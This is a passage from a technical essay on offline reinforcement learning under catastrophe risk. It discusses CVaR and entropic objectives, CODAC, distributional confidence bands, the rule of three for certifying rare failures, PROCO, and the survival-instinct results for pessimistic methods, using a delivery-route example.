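At α = 1, this is the bound from expected return, which has no factor α. For the main road, that bound is 2.17% even with a perfect estimate, compared with 0.11% from CVaR_0.05 and 0.02% from CVaR_0.01. The improvement is smaller when the return varies for ordinary reasons. If traffic spreads the main road's return evenly between 0.80 and 1.00, CVaR_0.05 is 0.805, and the bound falls from 10% with expected return to about 1% with CVaR_0.05.

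A policy that maximises CVaR can still risk a wreck. At a 0.1% wreck rate, the shortcut's CVaR_0.05 is slightly above the main road's 0.900, so the policy takes the shortcut. It does so at any wreck rate below α × 0.02/0.92, which is 0.11% at α = 0.05. The limit for a policy that maximises expected return was 2.17%.

### Lowering every quantile

Conservative offline distributional actor-critic (CODAC) is the method that Ma and colleagues trained to do well on the worst tenth of episodes, and that kept out of the risky region. It estimates the quantiles of the return for each state-action pair. Its recursion is like the one for Q-values, but it combines the reward with the whole distribution of later returns instead of their average.

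CODAC then adds a penalty on the quantiles. If the method measures the distance between distributions by the average squared difference of their quantiles, and each table entry can vary freely, one round of training gives

new quantile at τ = target quantile at τ − w c₀(s, a)/2

Here w is the penalty weight, and c₀(s, a) is larger for actions that are rare in the log. The usual choice is c₀ = μ/π̂_β − 1, the correction from conservative Q-learning (CQL). The shift is the same for every τ, so the penalty moves the whole distribution down without changing its shape, and any information about a bad tail has to come from the log.

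The main theorem requires c₀ to be positive and compares the shift with

Δ(s, a) = (1/ζ) √( (5S/n) log(4SA/δ) )

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and n is the number of records of the pair. If the shift is at least Δ for every pair, then with probability at least 1 − δ every estimated quantile lies at or below the true one. This holds for all logged states, all actions and all levels τ at once. It gives valid lower bounds on the expected return and on CVaR at every α, so an operator can choose α after training without losing confidence.

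The theorem assumes that every action occurs in every logged state and that the method can choose any smooth distribution, which excludes neural networks. It also assumes that the true function F is smooth and has a slope of at least ζ throughout the range of returns. The delivery example violates this assumption, because F jumps at 0 and at 0.92 and is flat in between.

Rare catastrophes generally fit this condition badly. If returns range from 0 to 1, a slope of at least ζ means that at least a fraction ζx of episodes return less than x, so CVaR_α is at most α/(2ζ). A policy can then have a CVaR_α above 0.5 only if ζ is below α, and in that case Δ grows at least as fast as 1/α as α shrinks. With one state, two actions, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.05, reducing Δ to 0.25 takes more than 160,000 records of each action.

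The trained version of CODAC also departs from the theorem. Ma and colleagues note that adding a constant to c₀ makes it positive, but their training objective uses the original form, which is negative for common actions. As with CQL, training can therefore raise the estimates for a route that the drivers often took, and in CODAC the increase applies to every quantile, including those that represent wrecks.

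The experiments are more encouraging. Besides the moving point, Ma and colleagues tested a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a goal, with a region on the way that occasionally gave a large penalty. The data again came from an agent trained to maximise average return. The table gives results over 100 test episodes, averaged over five training runs. ORAAC is an earlier risk-averse method that stays close to the logged behaviour by imitating it.

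| Method | Point: average of worst tenth | Robot: average return | Robot: average of worst tenth | Robot: steps in risky region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODAC, trained on worst tenth | −14.7 | −456 | −687 | 348 |
| CODAC, trained on average | −52.0 | −433 | −847 | 936 |
| CQL | −43.4 | −968 | −1,887 | 1,854 |
| ORAAC | −64.1 | −788 | −1,247 | 1,196 |
| Agent that supplied the data | −49.9 | −866 | −1,423 | 2,247 |

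For the robot, training on the tail cut the time in the risky region by almost two thirds compared with training on the average, but did not eliminate it. Ma and colleagues also tested walking and running tasks, with rewards changed to represent random damage. Training on the tail improved the worst tenth of episodes, compared with training on the average, for only about half of those datasets. On one walking dataset it did clearly worse, scoring 902 against 1,159. They suspect that training became unstable because CVaR estimates vary more than averages do.

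The weight of the penalty was chosen by running policies in the environment. An operator whose test runs could destroy a vehicle can't tune it that way.

### How the error grows as the tail shrinks

A learner has to estimate CVaR from the log, and a smaller tail makes this harder. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, prove pessimistic guarantees for a class of risk measures that includes CVaR. Their method uses the identity

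CVaR_α = max over b of { b − E[max(b − return, 0)]/α }

The best b is the α-quantile of the return. For a fixed b, the expectation is an ordinary average, so pessimistic value iteration can handle it once the state also records how much of b the agent still has to collect. The algorithm does this for a grid of values of b and keeps the one with the best pessimistic score. With K logged episodes of H steps, the gap in CVaR is of order

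(H²/α) √(C*S/K)

up to logarithms and an error from the grid. C* now measures how well the log covers the policy with the best CVaR. Substituting this gap for the loss in CVaR in the inequality for p multiplies it by α, which cancels the 1/α. The tail guarantee therefore shrinks the part of the bound that more data cannot remove, but the part that depends on data is as large as it is for expected return.

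The 1/α in the gap seems too pessimistic when the log covers the policy evenly. At the best b, max(b − return, 0) is positive in at most a fraction α of episodes, so if returns span a range D, its variance is at most αD². Averaging over n episodes and dividing by α gives a standard error of at most D/√(αn), as expected from αn episodes. Estimating the worst 1% therefore uses about 1% of the data. In the bound on p, multiplying by α makes this error proportional to √(α/n), so part of the gain remains.

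The table applies this to 10,000 trips on the main road. The last two columns give the size of the data-dependent part under each rate, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Tail level α | Trips in the tail | Part that more data cannot remove | Error in CVaR grows as 1/α | Error in CVaR grows as 1/√α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.17% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.22% | 1% | 0.32% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.022% | 1% | 0.10% |
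| 0.001 | 10 | 0.002% | 1% | 0.03% |

Which rate is right depends on the log. Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound for their class of measures, but for CVaR it equals zero whenever α is below 1 − 1/(2H), so it can't show that the 1/α is necessary. A result on evaluating a fixed policy comes closer. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, bounded the error of CVaR and many other risk measures at once for problems with one decision. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, extended this to longer episodes and gave a lower bound of order

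(D/α) √( E[ρ²]/n )

Here ρ is the importance ratio of a logged episode, or how many times more likely the new policy is to choose the episode's actions than the behaviour policy was. The bound can't hold for arbitrarily small tails, because an error in CVaR never needs to exceed D. If the log comes from the evaluated policy itself, every ρ is 1 and the error grows only as 1/√α. The faster growth is plausible when the new policy's worst episodes are much rarer in the log than they will be after deployment, since a few heavily weighted episodes then determine the estimate.

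If rewards are never negative, the objective of Wang and colleagues also gives the agent no incentive to avoid a catastrophe once it has collected b, because max(b − return, 0) then stays at zero. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step for up to 100 steps and b is 90. A catastrophe in the last ten steps then has no effect on the objective.

Wang and colleagues also analyse a version that applies CVaR to the next state's value at every step, which counts late catastrophes but can greatly exaggerate the total risk. If each of 100 steps carries a 0.05% chance of catastrophe, the chance over the whole episode is 4.9%. Applying CVaR_0.05 at each step multiplies the per-step chance by 20, to 1%, which raises the calculated chance for the episode to 63%.

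The entropic risk measure weights low returns more heavily instead of cutting off a tail:

ERM_β = −(1/β) log E[ e^(−β × return) ]

A larger β > 0 means more aversion to risk. The same reasoning as for CVaR gives

p ≤ (e^(β(U − ERM_β)) − 1) / (e^(β(U − L)) − 1)

With β = 10, this is about 0.002% for the main road. But *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* proves that the number of records a pessimistic method needs grows exponentially with β/(1 − γ), and that no method can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case. At γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the exponential factor is about 22,000.

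For a single decision, the exponential arises because the bound on p falls roughly as e^(−β(U − L)), and a log is likely to contain an event that rare only if it has about e^(β(U − L)) records. However, the theorem applies the measure step by step. With discounting, this differs from applying it to the total return, and the inequality for p covers only the total return.

### Bounding the whole return distribution

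An operator who already has a policy can bound p without going through CVaR. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate F for a new policy from n logged episodes:

F̂(x) = (1/n) Σ ρᵢ × [1 if the return of episode i is at most x, otherwise 0]

One method computes confidence intervals for F, the cumulative distribution function of the return, at several chosen returns. It then uses the fact that F never decreases to join the intervals into a band that contains all of F with probability at least 1 − δ. Every catastrophic episode has a return of at most L, so p is at most F(L), and the upper edge of the band at L is an upper bound on p.

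Suppose the drivers tossed a coin to choose between the two routes, and the new policy always takes the main road. Each main-road trip then has ρ = 2 and each shortcut trip ρ = 0. If no main-road trip ended in a wreck, F̂(0) is 0. With 200 trips and δ = 0.05, a simple interval based on Hoeffding's inequality gives p ≤ 17%. Chandak and colleagues use an interval designed for weighted averages like this one.

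This formula counts catastrophes directly, which works better than subtracting the weighted share of safe episodes from 1. If the coin had come up "main road" only 93 times, the second method would have estimated a 7% wreck rate for the main road even with no recorded wrecks. The variance formulas of Huang and colleagues support the direct count, because one source of its variance is small where F is close to zero.

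The same band gives simultaneous bounds on the mean, the quantiles and CVaR, but the bound on CVaR adds nothing to the bound on p. The lowest CVaR the band allows comes from putting as much probability as possible on the lowest return. This CVaR equals the lowest return until the band's upper edge at that return drops below α. With a Hoeffding interval, δ = 0.05 and data from the evaluated policy itself, that takes about 15,000 trips without a catastrophe for α = 0.01. By then the band already bounds p below 1%.

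The method requires the behaviour policy's probability of choosing each logged action, and that policy must have had a real chance of taking every action the new policy may take. The ratios multiply over the steps of an episode, so the variance can grow exponentially with its length. In simulations of diabetes treatment, recommendations and navigation, the bounds on CVaR needed more data to tighten than the bounds on the median.

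Chandak and colleagues also allow for change after deployment. If F may shift by up to some amount at any return value, they widen the band by that amount. Allowing a shift of 0.01 adds one percentage point to the bound on p, which matters little when estimating a median return but a lot when bounding the probability of a catastrophe.

Huang and colleagues reduce the variance by combining the weighted logged data with a learned model of the environment. Their estimator had the lower error in most tests, which used a gridworld with a cliff and a diabetes simulator with 200 steps per episode. The model alone was good at estimating the low-cost end of the distribution but poor at estimating the high-cost end, where the harmful outcomes are.

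### Recorded catastrophes and clean logs

Tail objectives help most when the log contains catastrophes that have little effect on the average return. With 100 trips on each route, a 3% wreck rate and α = 0.05, the tail consists of the five worst trips on each route, and one recorded wreck lowers the shortcut's CVaR to 0.736. Both routes have the same penalty, so a pessimistic learner that maximises CVaR takes the main road whenever the log contains a wreck. It picks the shortcut for 4.8% of logs, compared with 42% for the learner that maximises expected return.

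The advantage disappears when the log has many more trips on one route than the other. In the log with 900 shortcut trips, 27 of them wrecks, and 100 clean main-road trips, CVaR_0.05 is 0.368 for the shortcut and 0.900 for the main road. A penalty that grows as 1/α is 20 times as large as before, about 0.99 for the shortcut and 2.96 for the main road. After the penalty, the shortcut scores −0.62 and the main road −2.06, so the learner picks the shortcut. If the algorithm sets negative scores to 0, the two routes tie.

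*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* applies a tail estimate to intensive care records, which include deaths, to find states from which death is unavoidable. One of its two models assigns a return of −1 to an episode that ends in death and 0 to any other. The method flags a treatment if the estimated CVaR of this return falls below a threshold and the second model, for recovery, gives the same result. The paper reports 20% more detections than a previous method that used expected values, and warnings that came 10 hours earlier on average.

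If a return can only be −1 or 0, and p is the probability of −1, the exact CVaR_α is −min(1, p/α). For any c between 0 and 1, checking whether CVaR_α is below −c is therefore the same as checking whether p is above αc, which is a stricter limit than c. Some of the earlier warning may come from this stricter limit, and some from better estimates of the distribution.

No choice of α helps if the log contains no catastrophe. At a 0.1% wreck rate, the main road is better under CVaR_0.01 (0.900 against 0.828). But in a log without wrecks, the shortcut's recorded CVaR is 0.92 at every α, so the learner takes the shortcut.

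A confidence band does allow for wrecks that the log doesn't contain, because its upper edge assigns some probability to the lowest return. That probability depends on the number of trips and on δ, so a smaller α doesn't reduce it.

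## How small a catastrophe probability can a fixed dataset certify?

The number of logged trips limits how small a catastrophe probability any method can certify, whatever its penalty, objective or algorithm.

### Two worlds that produce the same log

Suppose there are two possible worlds that differ only in the shortcut. In the safe world, the shortcut never destroys the vehicle. In the risky world, it does so with probability q on each trip. The log contains n shortcut trips, all of them clean in the safe world. In the risky world, they are all clean with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and in that case the log has the same distribution as in the safe world. An algorithm's choice depends only on the log, so after a clean record it must choose the shortcut with the same probability in both worlds, even if it randomizes.

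Suppose an algorithm takes the shortcut after a clean record and avoids it after any recorded wreck. In the risky world, its catastrophe probability averaged over logs is

q(1 − q)ⁿ

With a 3% wreck rate and 100 trips, this is 0.14%, the same as LCB's figure once a wreck had a large penalty. A higher wreck rate makes clean logs rarer, and a lower one makes the trips after them less dangerous. The product peaks at q = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718. For n = 100, the peak is about 0.37%, at a wreck rate of about 1%. An algorithm could halve this risk by taking the shortcut after only half of the clean logs, but it would also give up half of the shortcut's extra return in the safe world. To remove the risk entirely, it would have to never take the shortcut after a clean log.

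These averages understate the problem for a long deployment. If an operator logs n trips and then runs the policy for n more, the chance of a clean log followed by at least one wreck is (1 − q)ⁿ × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ). For any n, this chance peaks at 1/4, so there is a wreck rate at which a quarter of operators see a clean log and then lose a vehicle within n more trips. With 100 logged trips and 10,000 deployed ones, the chance peaks at a wreck rate of about 0.046%, where about 95% of operators see a clean log and then lose at least one vehicle.

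*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses the same argument in a lower bound for robust reinforcement learning, which judges a policy by its return in the worst environment close to a nominal one. In one state, one action always leads to the same next state, and another fails to with a small probability p. The two worlds differ in which action is which. N samples of each action look the same in both worlds with probability (1 − p)^N, and whichever action the learner then prefers is wrong in one of the worlds. For N up to about 0.29/p, that probability is at least 3/4, so the learner fails in one of the worlds with probability at least 3/8.

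### The rule of three

The same formula shows what a clean record does establish. A wreck rate q produces n clean trips with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so an operator who accepts a failure probability δ can rule out every rate for which this is below δ. The upper limit U solves

(1 − U)ⁿ = δ, which gives U = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n

For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the catastrophe probability is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For n = 100, the rule gives 3% and the exact limit is 2.95%. If the true rate were 3%, a log of this size would contain no catastrophes 4.8% of the time.

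No valid method can report a limit below U after a clean log. If a method reported a smaller limit U′ and the true catastrophe rate lay between U′ and U, the log would be clean with probability greater than δ. The method would be wrong whenever the log was clean, so its error probability would exceed the allowed δ.

The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for n above 30, to surgeons who report complication rates of zero. Under the rule, 50 operations without a death are compatible with a mortality of up to 6%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require the rule for side effects that did not appear in a drug's trials, although it can overstate how common a side effect is.

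Comparing options by their upper limits can also mislead, because it favours familiar options, as the section on expected cost showed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that conservative limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and argues for stating prior knowledge openly instead.

### How many clean tries a limit takes

The penalties in pessimistic methods give much looser limits than the rule of three. After 100 clean trips and at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of √(ln 20/200), or 12%. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that uses the recorded variance V:

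mean ≤ recorded mean + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

For a clean log, only the last term remains, and it gives a limit of about 9%, while the exact limit is 3%. The differences grow as the limit shrinks.

| Rate to certify at 95% | Exact limit | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 clean tries | 862 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8,600 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 86,000 | 150 million |
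| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8.6 million | 1.5 trillion |

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses the exact formula, including the figure of 2,995, to decide when software may process documents automatically. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) gives Hoeffding's inequality for the case of no observed failures. For a rate of one in 10,000, that inequality requires 5,000 times as many tests as necessary. The exact formula doesn't apply to quantities that can also take values between 0 and 1, but the confidence intervals in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) do, and they adapt to small variance and to asymmetry.

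The exact limit also explains why the variance-aware bound in the section on return gaps, about 103/n, could never fall below about 3/n.

Even with the exact limit, certification can take an impractical amount of data. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) puts the rate of fatal accidents caused by human drivers at about one per 250 million kilometres. Showing with 95% confidence that an autonomous vehicle does no worse would take about 750 million kilometres of driving without a fatality.

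The table also assumes that the log contains no wrecks, which is likely only if the true rate is far below the limit. If a route wrecks the vehicle once in 20,000 trips, the chance of 30,000 trips without a wreck is only 22%. For an 80% chance of certifying that this route's wreck rate is below one in 10,000, the operator needs about 194,000 trips, and the log will contain about ten wrecks. When events are this rare, their number in the log approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number. *Best arm identification in rare events* (2023) uses this approximation for online advertising, where the algorithm can choose which option to test next, unlike an offline learner.

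In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) select the logged episodes that look safest, check the selection with 200 yes-or-no safety labels, and train a policy to imitate those episodes. If the labels support it, the procedure certifies with 90% confidence that at most 25% of the selected episodes exceeded the cost budget. It issued certificates for only four of 15 tasks. Certifying a rate of at most one in 10,000 in a very large pool would take about 23,000 labels at the same confidence, all showing no violation. Haroon and Fleming stress that the certificate covers the training set and not the policy, whose cost they only measure. The trained policies kept to their average-cost budgets on 12 of the 15 tasks.

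### Counts in longer episodes

In a longer episode, n is the number of times the log contains a particular action in a particular state. Suppose that, apart from catastrophes, the environment is deterministic, and the new policy follows a fixed path of H steps. If the catastrophe chances at those steps are q₁ to q_H, the policy survives an episode with probability

S = (1 − q₁) × … × (1 − q_H)

If the log contains n tries of each step, the probability that none of them ends in catastrophe is Sⁿ. The limit on 1 − S is therefore 3/n, the same as for a single decision, even if no logged episode follows the whole path. If the counts differ, the smallest count sets the limit, because all the risk could lie in the step with the fewest tries.

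When the environment is random, the policy reaches some states only occasionally. Let d be the probability that an episode of the new policy includes a given state-action pair, and d_μ the same probability for the logged episodes. N episodes contain about N × d_μ tries of the pair, so a clean record limits the pair's contribution to the catastrophe probability to about 3d/(N × d_μ). If C is the largest value of d/d_μ over all pairs, certifying a catastrophe probability p takes about

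N = 3C/p episodes

Suppose the drivers crossed a mountain pass once in 1,000 trips, and that the rest of the road is known to be safe. A policy that crosses the pass on every trip has C = 1,000, and certifying at most one wreck in 10,000 trips takes about 30 million logged trips. A policy that crosses it as rarely as the drivers did needs only 30,000, about 30 of which use the pass. But 30 crossings without a wreck don't rule out a wreck on almost 10% of crossings, so the certificate gives little assurance about a trip that uses the pass.

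Coverage also multiplies the data requirement in two lower bounds. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves one for expected return, and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* proves the other for the entropic risk measure.

A certificate for each step doesn't automatically extend to an episode. Even if a bound holds with high confidence at any one fixed state, a random trajectory may pass through states where the bound is wrong (*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, 2026).

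Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, solve this with bounds that hold for all state-action pairs at once. They limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a budget. The method adds the remaining budget to the state, so that the violation probability follows a recursion like the one for Q-values. At each step, it assumes the worst next-state probabilities p for which

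KL(P̂‖p) ≤ ( (d₀ − 1) log(n + 1) + log(|S||A|/ζ) )/n

Here P̂ contains the recorded frequencies, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, d₀ is the largest number of possible next states, and ζ is the failure probability. With the divergence in this direction, p can give positive probability to outcomes that never occurred in the data. After n clean tries, the left-hand side is −log(1 − q), which gives the rule of three with a larger number in place of 3. For 100 clean tries, two state-action pairs, two possible outcomes and ζ = 0.05, the limit is 8%. A limit of one in 10,000 requires about 157,000 clean tries of a pair, but that limit holds for every policy the learner might choose, including one it picks after seeing the data.

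Lu and Yi also prove that, apart from a term for learning the return, any method needs at least on the order of |S||A|/((1 − γ)ρ²) samples in the worst case, where ρ is the margin by which the comparison policy stays below the permitted violation probability. If the permitted probability is one in 10,000, ρ can't exceed 0.0001, so this comes to at least 100 million samples per state-action pair. But the worst case is taken over all permitted probabilities, and rare events should need far fewer samples, as the 194,000 trips above suggest. The theory also lets the learner sample every state and action equally often, whereas in a fixed log the drivers' choices determine the counts.

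### What can beat the limit

Certifying a smaller probability takes information beyond the clean records, and each kind relies on an assumption that the log can't verify.

**Known dynamics.** If the operator knows the transition probabilities, Lu and Yi's recursion gives the violation probability without any data. Weaker knowledge can also be enough. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 1%, then 299 tries without a wreck show, with 95% confidence, that a wreck is impossible. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) uses a known minimum probability to find all unsafe actions in a finite expected number of steps, though some exposure to unsafe events is needed. But if rocks fall on the road once in 10,000 trips, the assumption is false and the certificate of zero risk is wrong.

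Deliberately logging more trips in dangerous conditions can reduce the number of clean trips required, 3C/p. Suppose wrecks happen only on ice, which is present on 1% of trips after deployment but on half of the logged trips. Then C is 0.02, and 600 clean trips certify a wreck rate of at most one in 10,000. Without the assumption that wrecks happen only on ice, C is 1.98 and about 59,000 clean trips are needed.

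Engineers use the same idea in simulators, sampling dangerous conditions more often and reweighting the results. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) certifies such estimates on the assumption that the set of failures is monotone. For example, this might mean that a vehicle that crashes at one speed on a given amount of ice also crashes at higher speeds on more ice.

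Splitting a catastrophe into a near-miss and what follows it does not tighten the bound on its probability if all the data come from the same log. Suppose every wreck begins with a skid, and 100 of 10,000 trips without a wreck included a skid. By the rule of three, the chance that a skid ends in a wreck is at most 3%, with 95% confidence. Multiplying by the 1% skid rate gives 0.03%, the same bound the rule gives when applied directly to the 10,000 trips.

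Generating more data for the rare stages does help. *SCARCE* (2026) builds on subset simulation, which restarts a simulator from the near-misses of the previous stage. With N samples per stage and a conditional probability of 0.1 at each stage, the number of samples needed falls from about 100/P to N × |log₁₀ P|, where P is the probability of failure. For P = 0.0001 and N = 1,000, that is 4,000 samples instead of a million. A fixed log doesn't allow restarts, so an offline learner would need a reliable model or a known limit on how often near-misses become catastrophes. If the operator knew that at most one skid in 100 ends in a wreck, 100 trips without a skid would limit the wreck rate to 0.03%.

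If 30 junctions carry nearly the same risk, 1,000 tries without a catastrophe at each are almost as informative as 30,000 at one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) treats a state as familiar if it is close to earlier states where the agent asked for help. To certify a catastrophe probability of at most one in 10,000 by pooling data across junctions, the operator has to know that their risks differ by much less than that. The log is little help here because, as the paper notes, one observes only whether a catastrophe happened, never its probability.

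**A trusted safe action.** If the operator knows that the main road is safe, the learner can stay on it and avoid catastrophe in both worlds, giving up 0.02 of return per trip if the shortcut is safe too. The learner then doesn't need to certify the shortcut, though certifying it would still take just as many trips. However, the learner needs a known safe action in every state it can reach, and the same action may not be safe in all of them. For example, stopping the vehicle is safe at the depot but not on a motorway. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent ask a mentor instead, and show that in general any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

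*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines test miles for autonomous vehicles with prior confidence from simulation and from verification of safety subsystems. Suppose an operator starts out 90% sure that the wreck rate is at most one in 100,000 trips, and the other 10% lies just above one in 10,000, where clean trips are the weakest evidence against it. About 8,300 clean trips then give 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in 10,000. An operator who starts out only 50% sure needs about 32,700, more than the exact limit requires with no prior. An estimate from a simulator, like the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, also depends on how well the simulator's failures match the real ones.

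### Learning from few recorded violations

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, combine several of these assumptions. Their method, PROCO, is meant for logs with no violations, plus at most 100 separately recorded unsafe samples. They describe robot data in which a person stops the robot just before each collision. The last recorded state looks safe, but without intervention the robot's inertia would have carried it into the obstacle. The method works as follows:

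1. A large language model receives a description of the task and of the safety rule in words, and writes a cost function that is stricter than the rule.
2. The cost function has to flag every recorded unsafe sample and a moderate share of the safe ones. If it doesn't, the language model gets feedback and tries again.
3. Several neural networks learn from the log to predict the next state.
4. Starting from logged states, the method simulates short runs of the policy with random noise added to its actions, and keeps the runs that violate the rule.
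5. From the logged and simulated data, it learns which states lead unavoidably to a violation, using the most dangerous of the networks' predictions for each simulated step.
6. An existing offline safe learning algorithm uses these estimates to train the policy.

The theory assumes that violations are unavoidable within a fixed number of steps from such a state, and that the true next state is always among the networks' predictions. A second theorem replaces the assumption about predictions with a bound on the model's error, and also assumes that similar distributions of states have similar expected violations.

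Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated navigation and running tasks, after removing all violations from the training data. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost was at most 10 per episode. FISOR, an existing method, was safe on none of the tasks by itself and on 15 with PROCO added. Adding PROCO also cut FISOR's average normalised reward from 0.50 to 0.14, so the policies gained much of their safety by doing the tasks less well. Longer simulated runs made the policies less safe in the navigation tasks, where the environment is harder to predict.

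Each result averages 20 test episodes from each of three training runs. A policy with no violations in 60 episodes could still have a violation rate of up to 5%, so these tests can't certify that violations are rare either.

PROCO can detect dangers that follow predictably from a state, such as a robot moving too fast to stop. It's much less suited to the shortcut. The networks learn to predict the next state by minimising squared error, so if all the logged shortcut trips arrived safely, they will predict a safe arrival. The simulated trips would then never include a wrecked vehicle for the cost function to flag.

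*SafeMIL* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which the learner has a few episodes that people have marked as undesirable, many unlabelled ones, and no recorded rewards or costs. The learner is trained to avoid the undesirable behaviour, so it needs at least some examples of it.

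## Do pessimistic methods avoid catastrophes in experiments?

A policy may be much safer than any theorem can guarantee, and researchers can check its safety by running it in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. Some experiments give the learner no information about danger, so they show the effect of pessimism alone. Others also give the learner a recorded cost.

### Staying upright with the wrong reward

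Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that pessimistic methods can learn not to fall even when the rewards carry no information about falling. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms. Two of these, ATAC and PSPI, have pessimistic guarantees and train the Q-function to rate the policy's actions as low as is consistent with the log. Two others, conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning (IQL), are popular in practice; IQL learns only from actions in the log. The fifth, the decision transformer, predicts actions from a desired return and involves no pessimism.

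Fifteen of the logs came from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings of simulated robots. Li and colleagues replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the one-legged hopper or the two-legged walker falls. The table gives the average episode length in steps.

| Log | Steps in the log | Method | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
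|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 457.2 | ATAC | 808.4 | 840.2 | 999.7 | 998.9 | 997.6 |
| | | CQL | 851.1 | 503.7 | 594.7 | 447.2 | 962.2 |
| Walker, medium skill | 839.6 | ATAC | 976.9 | 990.2 | 999.7 | 997.8 | 999.8 |
| | | CQL | 991.0 | 130.4 | 105.3 | 86.9 | 321.5 |
| Hopper, random actions | 22.1 | ATAC | 79.3 | 567.2 | 714.2 | 552.7 | 958.8 |
| | | CQL | 48.4 | 16.7 | 41.8 | 28.4 | 6.0 |

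When trained with wrong rewards, ATAC's policies stayed upright for almost the whole episode on both medium logs and did the task well. On a scale where an expert scores about 100, the hopper scored 94.0 with zero rewards and 84.8 with true rewards. The policy that produced the log scored 44.3, and a clone of it scored 53.3.

The explanation depends on both the algorithms and the logs. A pessimistic method gives low values to anything the log doesn't cover, so it prefers actions that let it stay within the data for a long time. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves the problem of maximising the recorded reward, even if that reward is wrong, without ever taking a state-action pair that is missing from the log. Their proof covers ATAC, PSPI and value iteration with lower confidence bounds, among others, but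 not CQL.

In the hopper and walker logs, most long episodes are good ones, because a fall ends the episode. So a robot that stays within the data for 1,000 steps has to move as the robot did in the successful recordings. Li and colleagues show the same effect in a small grid where the agent must reach a key and avoid lava. The recording stopped if the agent touched lava, but the agent could stay at the key forever. Pessimistic value iteration learned to reach the key with all three wrong rewards, and behaviour cloning failed.

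The effect disappears when the log does not favour good behaviour in this way. A third robot, the half-cheetah, never ends an episode early. On its log of mixed medium and expert behaviour, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward and between 41 and 46 with the wrong ones, below the log's score of 64.4. The effect is also weaker on logs from many different policies, because a policy can stay within such data in many ways. On a hopper log of this kind, PSPI with negated rewards kept the robot upright for all 1,000 steps but made little progress, scoring 31.0 against 101.4 with the true reward.

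CQL, which gives low value estimates to rare actions, does much worse here than ATAC and PSPI at keeping the robot upright. On the walker's medium log, its policies fell after 87 to 322 steps with wrong rewards, far sooner than the policy that produced the log. Even with the true reward, they fell after 130 steps once Li and colleagues had removed the recorded falls. Li and colleagues suspect that CQL's training becomes unstable without a signal marking the end of an episode.

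### How much the averages reveal about falls

Each figure for a learned policy in the table is an average over 500 episodes, 50 from each of ten training runs. Average episode length does not show how many episodes ended in a fall. An average of 999.7 means that the 500 episodes lost about 150 steps in total, which could be a single fall at step 850 or 150 falls on the last step. For ATAC with zero rewards on the hopper's medium log, the standard error across runs is 0.3, the same as the shortfall from 1,000. This happens when a single run accounts for nearly all the lost steps, so probably nine of the policies hardly ever fell and one sometimes did.

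The results also depend on tuning. For each log and reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings, ran the resulting policies in the simulator and kept the setting with the best true score. As with CODAC, an operator of real vehicles couldn't tune this way. The tuning scores also don't always predict how new runs will perform. In one case, two tuning runs of PSPI averaged 925 steps per episode, but ten new runs with the same setting averaged 546, fewer than the 622 in the log.

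### When staying within the data is dangerous

Li and colleagues conclude that offline reinforcement learning is "intrinsically safe when data are safe". Formally, if the log covers only safe states and some safe policy can stay within the log's coverage, then with high probability the learned policy visits only safe states.

The theorem bounds the average of γ^T, where T is the step at which the policy first leaves the data. Late departures add little to this average, just as late costs add little to a discounted total.

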